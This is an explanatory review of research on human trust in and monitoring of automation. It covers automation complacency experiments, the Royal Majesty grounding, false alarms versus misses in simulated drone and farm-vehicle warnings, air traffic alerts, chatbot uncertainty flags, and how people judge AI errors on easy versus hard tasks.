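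Whether a check is worth making depends on the effort it takes, the probability of a failure and the loss if nobody notices it. For example, a clerk might use software that reads invoices. Checking an invoice takes her one minute, and correcting an error she let through takes an hour. If the software misreads one invoice in 100, skipping the checks adds an average of 0.6 minutes of corrections per invoice (60 ÷ 100). That is less than the minute a check takes, so she is right to skip them, even though she will let every error through. If the software misreads one in 20, the average rises to three minutes, and she should check.

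The same calculation applies to the gauges in the 1993 experiment. A fault that the automation missed stayed on display for up to ten seconds. The high-reliability automation missed two faults in a 600-second block, so a glance at a random moment had about a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. The low-reliability automation missed seven, which raised the chance to about 1 in 9. If a glance takes one second away from the other tasks, it is worthwhile only when missing a fault is as bad as losing more than 30 seconds of work on those tasks with the high-reliability automation, or more than about nine seconds with the low-reliability automation.

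If missing a fault is as bad as losing 20 seconds of work, people with the low-reliability automation should check the gauges every ten seconds, just often enough to catch every fault, and people with the high-reliability automation should ignore them. If missing a fault is as bad as losing 60 seconds of work, both groups should check every ten seconds. But the instructions did not say how bad it was to miss a fault, and they told people to focus on the other two tasks, so the 33% detection rate alone can't show that anyone checked too rarely.

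Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in 2004 with *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as it is in the 60-second example. People with constant, highly reliable automation, who had the higher penalties, came closer to that strategy over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this was inconsistent with complacency causing these people's poor monitoring. If they had increasingly taken the automation for granted, their monitoring should presumably have become less efficient.

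Moray and Inagaki are right about what a missed failure can prove, but their objection does not explain the difference between the groups. People with constant low-reliability automation had seven faults to catch in every block. The variable group had seven in its low-reliability blocks and only two in its high-reliability ones, so it never had more to catch than the constant low-reliability group. If catching 82% of them was worth the variable group's effort, it should have been worth at least as much effort to the constant low-reliability group. Yet that group did not do significantly better than the constant high-reliability group, and the two constant groups together caught only 33%. Unless the groups differed in how much they cared about missing a fault, they can't all have been monitoring optimally. This argument depends on a subgroup of about six people, so it would be stronger with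 a larger replication.

Researchers could instead use manual performance as the standard. The constant group clearly fell short of it, because its members had caught most malfunctions when doing the task by hand. But automation is meant to let people pay less attention to a task, so it would be strange to expect them to watch it as closely as before.

It is better to measure people's checking directly than to infer it from the failures they miss. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with help from an automatic system that diagnosed faults. They recorded which information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis and compared that with the information needed to verify it. People checked too little, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the automation fail during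 training checked more, though still not always enough. This measure assumes that full verification was worth the time, which Moray and Inagaki would question.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk concept, a familiar label that people mistake for an explanation. If an investigator says that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, the claim explains nothing and cannot be disproved. The definition that Parasuraman and colleagues quote from a NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents is open to this criticism because it begins with "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", and an investigator can rarely observe self-satisfaction.

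The criticism applies less to the 1993 experiment, because the researchers predicted which group would miss more failures before they saw the results. But the experiment would be just as informative without the word "complacency". The researchers measured how often people caught failures under different conditions, but did not establish whether those who missed them were self-satisfied, busy or following the instruction to focus on something else.

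### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the ship's automation failed.

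About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. This mode could not correct for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The map on the main console went on showing the ship on its planned route for about 33 hours, according to the ship's log, though Lee and See give 24 hours.

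The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and its own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But after the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it and the autopilot used the same compass and speed readings. Their estimates agreed even as both moved further from the true position, so the alarm could not sound.

The officers had learned to expect a warning when the GPS signal failed. In earlier failures, the map had jumped about, the alarm had usually sounded, and the trouble had passed within minutes. The crew had complained about these failures until the company moved the antenna a few months before the accident. The officers knew how to deal with this consistent type of error, which was easy to notice, but the loose cable caused a silent failure that could last the whole voyage.

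Every hour, the officer on watch also marked the ship's position on a paper chart, as the captain required. This was not an independent check because the officers took the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have shown the error. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS and Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm on the day of the accident and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

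Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C was worth the time it would have taken. If a silent failure happened on only one voyage in 10,000 and cost $7 million, it would cost $700 per voyage on average. The officers were already reading the GPS in the chart room every hour, and reading the Loran-C as well might have added a minute each time, or about 40 minutes over the whole voyage. Including the danger to the people on board would strengthen the case for checking. However, the failure rate here is invented. The officers also probably did not know that the GPS could fail without setting off the alarm, in which case they would have seen no benefit in checking for such a failure.

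In the last hours, the crew also had visible evidence that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but the GPS and the map matched what he expected, so he assumed it was the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights high above the water, and later blue and white water straight ahead, but he took no action.

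If the officers should have been looking for the letters on the receiver, missing them for 33 hours was complacency. They also showed automation bias when they trusted the map despite the missing buoy and the lookouts' reports.

The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people are poor monitors of automation, and suggested that the officers may have stopped using a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This explanation is plausible for the chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on watch aboard the ship. It is less convincing for the second officer, who ignored the most warnings but had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. If the GPS's long record influenced him, it was probably through what his colleagues told him and watching them work.

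An accident can show that a particular sequence of events is possible, and often which safeguards failed. But there was no second ship with a less reliable GPS to compare, so the accident can't show that the officers would have been more careful with one. The officers also gave their explanations after they knew how the voyage had ended. Investigators seldom examine voyages on which officers skipped the same checks and arrived safely, so the accident is little evidence of how often steady automation leads to trouble. The NTSB also identified probable causes other than overreliance: poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

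Investigators can be much more certain about the equipment than about the officers' attention. Someone had left the ship's depth alarm set at 0 metres, though the officers normally set it at 3 metres at sea. The ship crossed several areas shallow enough to trigger the normal setting, so the NTSB could conclude that the alarm would have warned the second officer in time, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Nobody can work out in the same way how years of reliable GPS affected the officers' attention. Experiments can vary a system's reliability and measure the effect, but the participants in the 1993 study spent only two hours with their automation.

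## False alarms and misses in simulated drone and vehicle warnings

The officers of the Royal Majesty assumed the ship was on course because its position alarm was silent. A warning system can also make the opposite error and sound when nothing is wrong. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so they need to know how each affects the people using the system. In the 2000s, several researchers studied these effects with simulated drones and farm vehicles.

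### How a threshold divides the errors

A detector takes a measurement, such as the strength of a radar echo, and sounds an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. Hazards tend to give stronger readings than harmless objects, but the readings overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the detector miss fewer hazards but give more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

Signal detection theory, the mathematical treatment of such decisions, separates the threshold from the detector's sensitivity, or how well its readings distinguish hazards from everything else. The usual measure is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of hazards that set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that do, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

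Suppose a vehicle meets 2,000 objects, of which 100 (5%) are hazards. At a low threshold, its detector catches 90% of the hazards and sounds for 10% of the harmless objects. At a high threshold, it catches 60% and sounds for 1%. *d′* is about 2.6 in both cases, so this could be the same detector at two settings.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that set off the alarm | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
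| Harmless objects that set off the alarm | 190 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| Alarms that are true | 90 of 280 (32%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |
| Silences that are safe | 1,710 of 1,720 (99.4%) | 1,881 of 1,921 (97.9%) |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value is the share of silences that are safe. At the low threshold, the detector sounds for only one harmless object in ten, but most alarms are false because there are 19 harmless objects for every hazard. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a broken detector that never sounded would score 95%, compared with 90% at the low threshold and 97% at the high one.

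An ideal operator weighs the time lost to checking and needless stops against the harm of hitting a hazard. Suppose a glance at the road takes the driver one second, a needless stop takes three, and hitting a hazard is as bad as losing 100 seconds.

| Situation | Average loss if the driver trusts the system without looking | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, low threshold | 68% × 3 = 2.0 seconds | Glance first |
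| Silence, low threshold | 0.6% × 100 = 0.6 seconds | Drive on |
| Alarm, high threshold | 24% × 3 = 0.7 seconds | Stop at once |
| Silence, high threshold | 2.1% × 100 = 2.1 seconds | Glance |

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting its silence), called "narrow reliance" below. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that an ideal operator's compliance depends only on how many alarms are true, and narrow reliance only on how many silences are safe. False alarms should therefore lower compliance, and misses should lower narrow reliance.

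### Flying a drone with an unreliable alarm

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested these predictions in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew a simulated drone along a route, searched the ground for targets and watched for system failures, with an alarm to help.

Sanchez describes laboratory reports from 2003 and 2004 that appear to cover the same experiments. In the 2003 report, people had no alarm, a perfect alarm, or a 67% reliable alarm whose errors were either all false alarms or all misses. People who got false alarms detected fewer failures than those who got misses or had no alarm. People who got misses found fewer targets on the ground, presumably because they were watching the gauges. In the 2004 report, unreliable alarms produced both kinds of error, and people responded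 to alarms faster when most of the errors were misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and narrow reliance were "relatively independent".

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked during a similar simulation. Ten system failures occurred during the flights. One unreliable alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while another gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

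| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Errors mostly false alarms | Errors mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quiet periods spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay is measured from the alarm, or from the failure for pilots without an alarm. Pilots whose alarm was more prone to misses watched the gauges more, but when it sounded they looked as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was more prone to false alarms were slow to look, and then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group before responding.

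These results mostly fit Meyer's distinction. However, the pilots with false alarms watched the gauges during quiet periods about twice as much as those with a perfect alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms had caused general distrust. But these pilots' alarm had also missed one failure in ten, so some extra watching was reasonable.

### Why false alarms might make people distrust silence

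In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley removed this ambiguity and made errors much more common. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds.

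The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group's alarm sounded for every failure, but also sounded 32 times when nothing was wrong. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely, but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right in 60% of trials. A third group had a perfect alarm, and a fourth had none. The experimenters told people which kind of error to expect, so the false-alarm group knew that the gauge was working whenever the alarm was silent, and the miss group knew that every alarm meant a real failure.

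| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time to respond after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The miss group did roughly what an ideal operator would. It responded to alarms as fast as the perfect-alarm group and caught 95% of the failures that its alarm missed. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people with constant automation caught only a third of the failures that the automation missed, but they had two other tasks and were told to focus on those. The students in the miss group had one other task, of equal priority, and had been warned that their alarm would miss failures.

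The false-alarm group complied less, as predicted. It responded slowly even to true alarms, though it still accepted 35% of the false ones. But it also did worse on the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error only in the part of each trial before any alarm or failure, when this group had no reason to look at the gauge. Its average error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss group and less than 135 in each of the other two. Its error was significantly higher than the perfect-alarm group's, but not significantly different from the miss group's. The researchers concluded that false alarms lower both compliance and narrow reliance, while misses lower only narrow reliance.

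They offered three possible explanations. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 in the perfect-alarm group and eight in the miss group, and the repeated interruptions may have disrupted its joystick control. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may convince people that the whole system is prone to error. Finally, people may have read the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm quickly.

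Dixon and colleagues doubted that people were reading the gauge ahead of alarms, because the false-alarm group responded slowly. That doesn't rule it out, since the group might have been even slower without reading ahead. Alarms came in nine trials out of ten, and judging each one meant comparing the gauge with a new range, so it made sense to prepare. If people did so, they could have been looking at the gauge when no alarm had sounded, even if they trusted the silence.

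Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on false alarms being easier to notice. They asked 60 students to search blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green cue appeared before every image and feedback followed every answer, so both kinds of error were equally visible. When 95% of red cues were correct, the students used the green ones too. They gave the green cues no weight when only 75% of red cues were correct, although 90% of green cues were correct in both conditions. Making the green cues less accurate had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones.

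Neither extra noise nor the visibility of false alarms easily explains this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may attend more closely to alarms than to silences, or may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. If they fear misses more, any loss of trust would first make them reluctant to accept that all is well.

Not every experiment shows the asymmetry. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task while a system warned them of aircraft on a collision course. One version gave ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft, and another gave 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots with more false alarms complied less with alerts but tracked better, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The two versions belonged to separate experiments, so differences between the pilots could have contributed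 to the result. The second version's lower threshold raised the number of alerts only from 46 to 58. The interruptions and checks may outweigh the benefit of fewer misses only when there are many more false alarms than this.

Driving studies conflict too. Sanchez describes an experiment by Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin in which people drove faster with a warning system prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, perhaps because they expected the first system to catch every obstacle. Maltz and Shinar found that false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduce narrow reliance.

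### False alarms and misses in the farm vehicle

Sanchez's deer-warning experiment varied the timing of errors (early, late or throughout the hour) and their type. Half the participants encountered ten false alarms and the other half ten misses. Everyone then encountered one error of the opposite type. Participants lost one acre of crop per collision, whether they had obeyed a false alarm or failed to notice a deer.

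The simulation's penalties can be used to calculate when participants should have looked outside. Participants lost an acre for every 15 seconds the drifting square spent at the edge of its box. A glance lasted 0.87 seconds on average, so they lost at most 0.06 acres by taking one.

| | Chance that the system is wrong | Average loss without looking | Is a glance worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm group, alarm | 10 in 60 | 0.17 acres | Yes |
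| False-alarm group, silence | 1 in 180 | 0.006 acres | Probably not |
| Miss group, alarm | 1 in 51 | 0.02 acres | Doubtful |
| Miss group, silence | 10 in 189 | 0.05 acres | Usually |

People's behaviour moved in this direction, but slowly. The false-alarm group came to look outside more often during alarms, and the miss group more often during silences. When errors came throughout the hour, most of the younger adults who got misses checked alarms for about half an hour before they began to trust them, although none of those alarms had been false. When the errors began only after half an hour of perfect performance, the two groups' responses to alarms diverged within about 12 minutes. Already knowing the system may have helped people recognise the pattern. Older adults took longer to adjust.

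False alarms did not clearly reduce narrow reliance here. Among younger adults who encountered errors late, the share looking outside during silences stayed below a third after false alarms began. It rose from about a quarter to two-thirds after misses began. Older adults did not show this contrast. Each group had ten people, and they encountered far fewer false alarms than the students with the hard-to-read gauge.

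Experience with real farm vehicles made people more cautious. In a separate experiment with 20 young men who had driven such vehicles, most of those who experienced misses kept checking the alarms until the end. Sanchez suggests that farmers may see any error as a sign of lasting damage, or may be more aware of the consequences of a collision.

Once people had adapted to one kind of error, they usually missed the exception, an error of the other kind. Across both experiments, 123 of 140 people missed it, whereas people caught 54% of the other errors. Most of those who missed it were probably right not to check, given what they had seen so far. The same habit could be disastrous where the rare error means losing much more than an acre.

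The false-alarm group also trusted the system more than the miss group did, although false alarms did more harm in the drone experiments. The difference may reflect how much work each type of error created. The system was silent for about three-quarters of the hour, so the miss group had far more occasions to check. In the study with the hard-to-read gauge, false alarms created the extra work because an alarm sounded in almost every trial.

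### Recent errors and the first failure

In the farm vehicle, late errors reduced trust ratings most among older adults, who also estimated the system's reliability as lower when its errors came late. Younger adults' estimates did not depend on the timing. The group with errors throughout looked outside significantly more often than the early-error group, a different pattern from the trust ratings. A rating at the end may depend heavily on the last half hour, whereas glances were counted over the whole session.

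In 2002, Wickens and Xu proposed that the first failure after a run of successes reduces trust and reliance more than later failures do, especially if people expected the system to be perfect. The late-error group had the best opportunity to show this effect, because its first error followed half an hour without any. Sanchez compared how many people looked outside just before and just after each error. In the late-error group, noticeably more people looked outside after the first error. There was no clear increase when errors began early, but many of those people had been checking from the first minute, which left less room for one.

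Other evidence is mixed. Sanchez cites Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment as support for the effect and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu as evidence against it. In an experiment by Victor Riley, people used automation at least as much after each failure as before it.

Even a larger first drop would not prove that people treat first failures differently. In the updating equation used earlier for the pasteurisation plant, trust moves 40% of the way towards 40 after every fault. An operator who starts at 90 loses 20 points after one fault and 12 after a second that follows immediately. The first drop is larger only because her trust was further from 40. A fairer test would compare the first failure with a later one that happens after trust has returned to its original level.

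### The cry-wolf effect and its limits

People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to true ones or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Sanchez notes that many experiments on this effect gave people no way to check an alarm, so they could show distrust only by ignoring it. When people can check an alarm, they usually do so instead of ignoring it.

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, describe four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek that found a weaker cry-wolf effect when people could check whether alarms were right. But checking takes time, and people may stop doing it. In Schuler and Yang's own experiment, 41 students steered a simulated drone on one screen and could switch to another to look for threats in photographs. The system's alarms were right 70% of the time, and its silences were right 84% of the time. Between the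 first and last quarters of the session, the share of alarms that students obeyed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%.

The average for alarms doesn't show how much the students differed. By the last quarter, about 15 students almost always obeyed alarms without checking, and a similar number almost never did. Over the session, the students got better at steering but not at detecting threats. They seem to have used the system mainly to free up attention for steering.

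Alarms in real air traffic control can be false most of the time. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 collision alerts to be false.

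The US report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. This alone isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because ignoring a false alert may be the right thing to do. Friedman-Berg and colleagues based their estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so they might have counted an alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

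A better test is whether controllers who get more false alerts respond worse to true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 collision alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to leave true ones unanswered or respond to them late. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar anyway, so they can judge many alerts at a glance and may already have seen the problem. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, especially since their traffic and staff may differ.

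### The 70% estimate

According to Schuler and Yang, Wickens and Dixon concluded in a 2007 review of earlier experiments that a warning or diagnostic aid may not be worth using if it is right less than about 70% of the time. In the eye-tracking study, busy pilots with 60%-reliable alarms detected far fewer failures than those with no alarm, which fits this estimate.

But the 70% figure can't be a general rule. If hazards occur 5% of the time, a detector that never sounds is 95% accurate and useless. The type of error also matters, even when accuracy and event rate are the same. In the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge, people with 60%-reliable alarms detected failures significantly worse than people without an alarm only when the alarms' errors were false alarms.

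Results near the threshold also depend on how people use the aid. In the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, the less accurate cues would have been right about 81% of the time, with a *d′* of 1.93. Once students had some practice, they scored 1.46 with these cues and 1.41 without them, not a significant difference. They would have done better by obeying every cue. An aid can therefore fail to help because people give its advice too little weight. Conversely, Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

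### Needless warnings and unflagged mistakes in chatbots

A chatbot that marks some of its answers as doubtful works a little like an alarm. A warning on a correct answer resembles a false alarm, and a wrong answer without a warning resembles a miss. If a chatbot gave 2,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flagged them at the same rates as the vehicle's detector, it would flag 280 answers and miss 10 errors at the low threshold, compared with 79 flagged answers and 40 missed errors at the high threshold.

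If people respond to flags as they do to alarms, needless flags should make them slower to take flags seriously. Many needless flags might also make them check unflagged answers, as false alarms may have done in the gauge experiment. Unflagged mistakes should also make them check unflagged answers, but probably only if they discover the mistakes. At the end of every 30-second trial, the students with the gauge saw whether they had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax may not learn of a mistake for a year, if at all, so misses may reduce narrow reliance much less.

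Checking a chatbot's answer can also take much longer than a glance at the road. Suppose it takes five minutes, and using a wrong answer loses an hour. At the high threshold, accepting an unflagged answer loses an average of 1.2 minutes (2.1% of an hour), so checking it isn't worthwhile. At the low threshold, accepting a flagged answer loses an average of 19 minutes, so checking it is worthwhile even though two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. An ideal user would therefore check only the flagged answers at either threshold, and would accept all the unflagged mistakes.

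Chatbot refusals fit the analogy less well. A driver who hears a false alarm can check the road, but a person whose harmless question is refused has nothing to check and must rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. A needless refusal may therefore do more harm than a needless warning, and she may learn to avoid the chatbot for that kind of question instead of ignoring its warnings.

A chatbot that doesn't flag its mistake omits a warning and also gives wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. When a deer alarm stays silent, the driver has to notice the deer herself, but a chatbot's wrong answer gives the user something definite to believe.

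None of the alarm experiments described here used a chatbot, so they do not test these predictions directly. A direct test would keep the share of wrong answers the same and vary how many answers the chatbot flags. It would separately record how often people check flagged and unflagged answers, and would tell only some participants which answers had been wrong. It would also need to treat simple flags separately from hedged wording, which can express many degrees of doubt.

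## Errors on easy tasks, from target-detection aids to generative AI

A driver may forgive a warning system that misses a deer in thick fog, where she would probably have missed it too, but be less forgiving if it misses one in bright sunlight. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments on whether errors on easy cases damage trust more than errors on difficult ones.

### Missing the easy targets

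Participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid erred only on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

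The first result is odd because an aid that missed targets only on easy trials missed none on difficult trials, so people were rejecting its advice where it was most useful to them. In an invented example, someone searches 50 easy and 50 difficult images and, working alone, gets 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones right. Two aids are each right on 90 of the 100 images, but one makes all 10 of its errors on easy images and the other makes all 10 on difficult ones.

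| Images judged correctly (invented numbers) | Easy | Difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Always following the aid that errs on difficult images | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Always following the aid that errs on easy images | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Following the aid that errs on easy images only when the image is difficult | 49 | 50 | 99 |

The aid that errs on easy images helps her more if she knows where it fails, since she hardly needs help with those images. If its mistakes lead her to stop using it altogether, she gets only 79 right. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators specifically about an aid's limitations, so that they could compare its accuracy with their own.

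Errors on easy tasks might reduce trust simply because people notice them. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, attributes the effect to an aid's errors standing out when the task is easy. Someone who can't find a well-hidden target may never learn that the aid missed it too.

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) found evidence that fits this explanation. They showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones and the third on impossible ones. A request for pockets and a hood is easy, for example, while a plan to buy "a new cheap one" could refer to either product. People rated the classifier with easy errors as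 the least accurate and the one with impossible errors as the most accurate.

Two more classifiers made no mistakes. People thought the one that sorted a mixture of easy, difficult and impossible sentences was less accurate than the one that sorted only easy sentences, probably because they counted some of its correct answers as wrong. The ratings may therefore reflect only how many errors people thought they saw, rather than any further conclusion about what the classifier could do.

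### Expectations of perfect automation

An error also surprises people more if they expected none. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave a verdict. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

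An explanation can limit what people conclude from an error. If a student knows that tree shadows can cause the aid to make mistakes, an error on a shaded slide gives her little reason to doubt the aid on open ground. But the explanation can help her decide when to check the aid only if it specifies where errors are likely. A vague explanation may just make errors seem excusable, which would account for the undeserved trust.

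People may explain errors to themselves even when nobody offers an explanation. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students who thought their tutor was either human or AI, one participant attributed a grading mistake to the limits of AI memory, and another attributed one to ordinary human fallibility. Two remarks cannot show that these explanations affect trust, and the study leaves that question to future work.

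Researchers call the expectation of flawless performance a "perfect automation" schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this schema is a reason people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found something similar when they asked people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered various maths questions correctly. For ChatGPT, 43% of the estimates were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen person. Few people gave 100% for every question, though, so most did not expect ChatGPT to be perfect at maths as a whole.

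### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

High expectations may help explain why people sometimes reject algorithms that outperform humans. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to tie their pay to the future predictions of either a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

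Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave more weight to numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues mostly studied how people used advice before learning how accurate it was, whereas aversion was strongest among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes. The students at Fort Sill showed both reactions, trusting the aid at first and later distrusting it.

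According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Anthis, Cha and colleagues add in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) that reliance depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective, and on whether the algorithm is described as a novice or an expert. An experimenter who presents an "expert" algorithm for an objective task and never shows its errors is therefore likely to find algorithm appreciation.

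People may lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human without applying a double standard, simply because they expected more of the algorithm. In the updating equation used earlier for the pasteurisation plant, a fault lowers trust by 20 points if trust starts at 90, but by only 10 if it starts at 65. A preference for an inferior human forecaster is harder to excuse, because people had already seen the algorithm do better.

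### Treating human difficulty as AI difficulty

Even people who notice every error may conclude more from an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with two assumptions. People assume that an agent has a single level of ability in a field such as maths, so that its results on one question are evidence about all the others. They also assume that questions that are hard for humans are hard for AI, which the researchers call human projection:

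perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who judges the AI's difficulties correctly, to 1, for someone who judges them entirely by human standards.

This reasoning works well for people. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong pupils answer 98.2% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak pupils answer 90% and 20% correctly. After a single answer, the teacher can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the pupil is strong.

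| The pupil's answer (invented numbers) | Probability that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| Fails an easy question | 15% |
| Fails a hard question | 33% |
| Passes an easy question | 52% |
| Passes a hard question | 75% |

Failing an easy question is the strongest sign that a pupil is weak, because strong pupils hardly ever do it. A teacher learns almost nothing when a pupil passes an easy question, since nearly all pupils pass.

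Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether the same reasoning works for AI. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for humans, including questions that nearly all the adults got right, so failing an easy question was no worse a sign of its overall performance than failing a hard one.

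People expected otherwise, estimating on average that ChatGPT would get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their estimates for a randomly chosen person fell from 85% to 30%. The decline for ChatGPT was about half as steep, which might mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. However, among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, estimates for humans declined almost exactly as those for ChatGPT did. People may therefore have judged difficulty the same way for both and thought that ChatGPT was better at maths.

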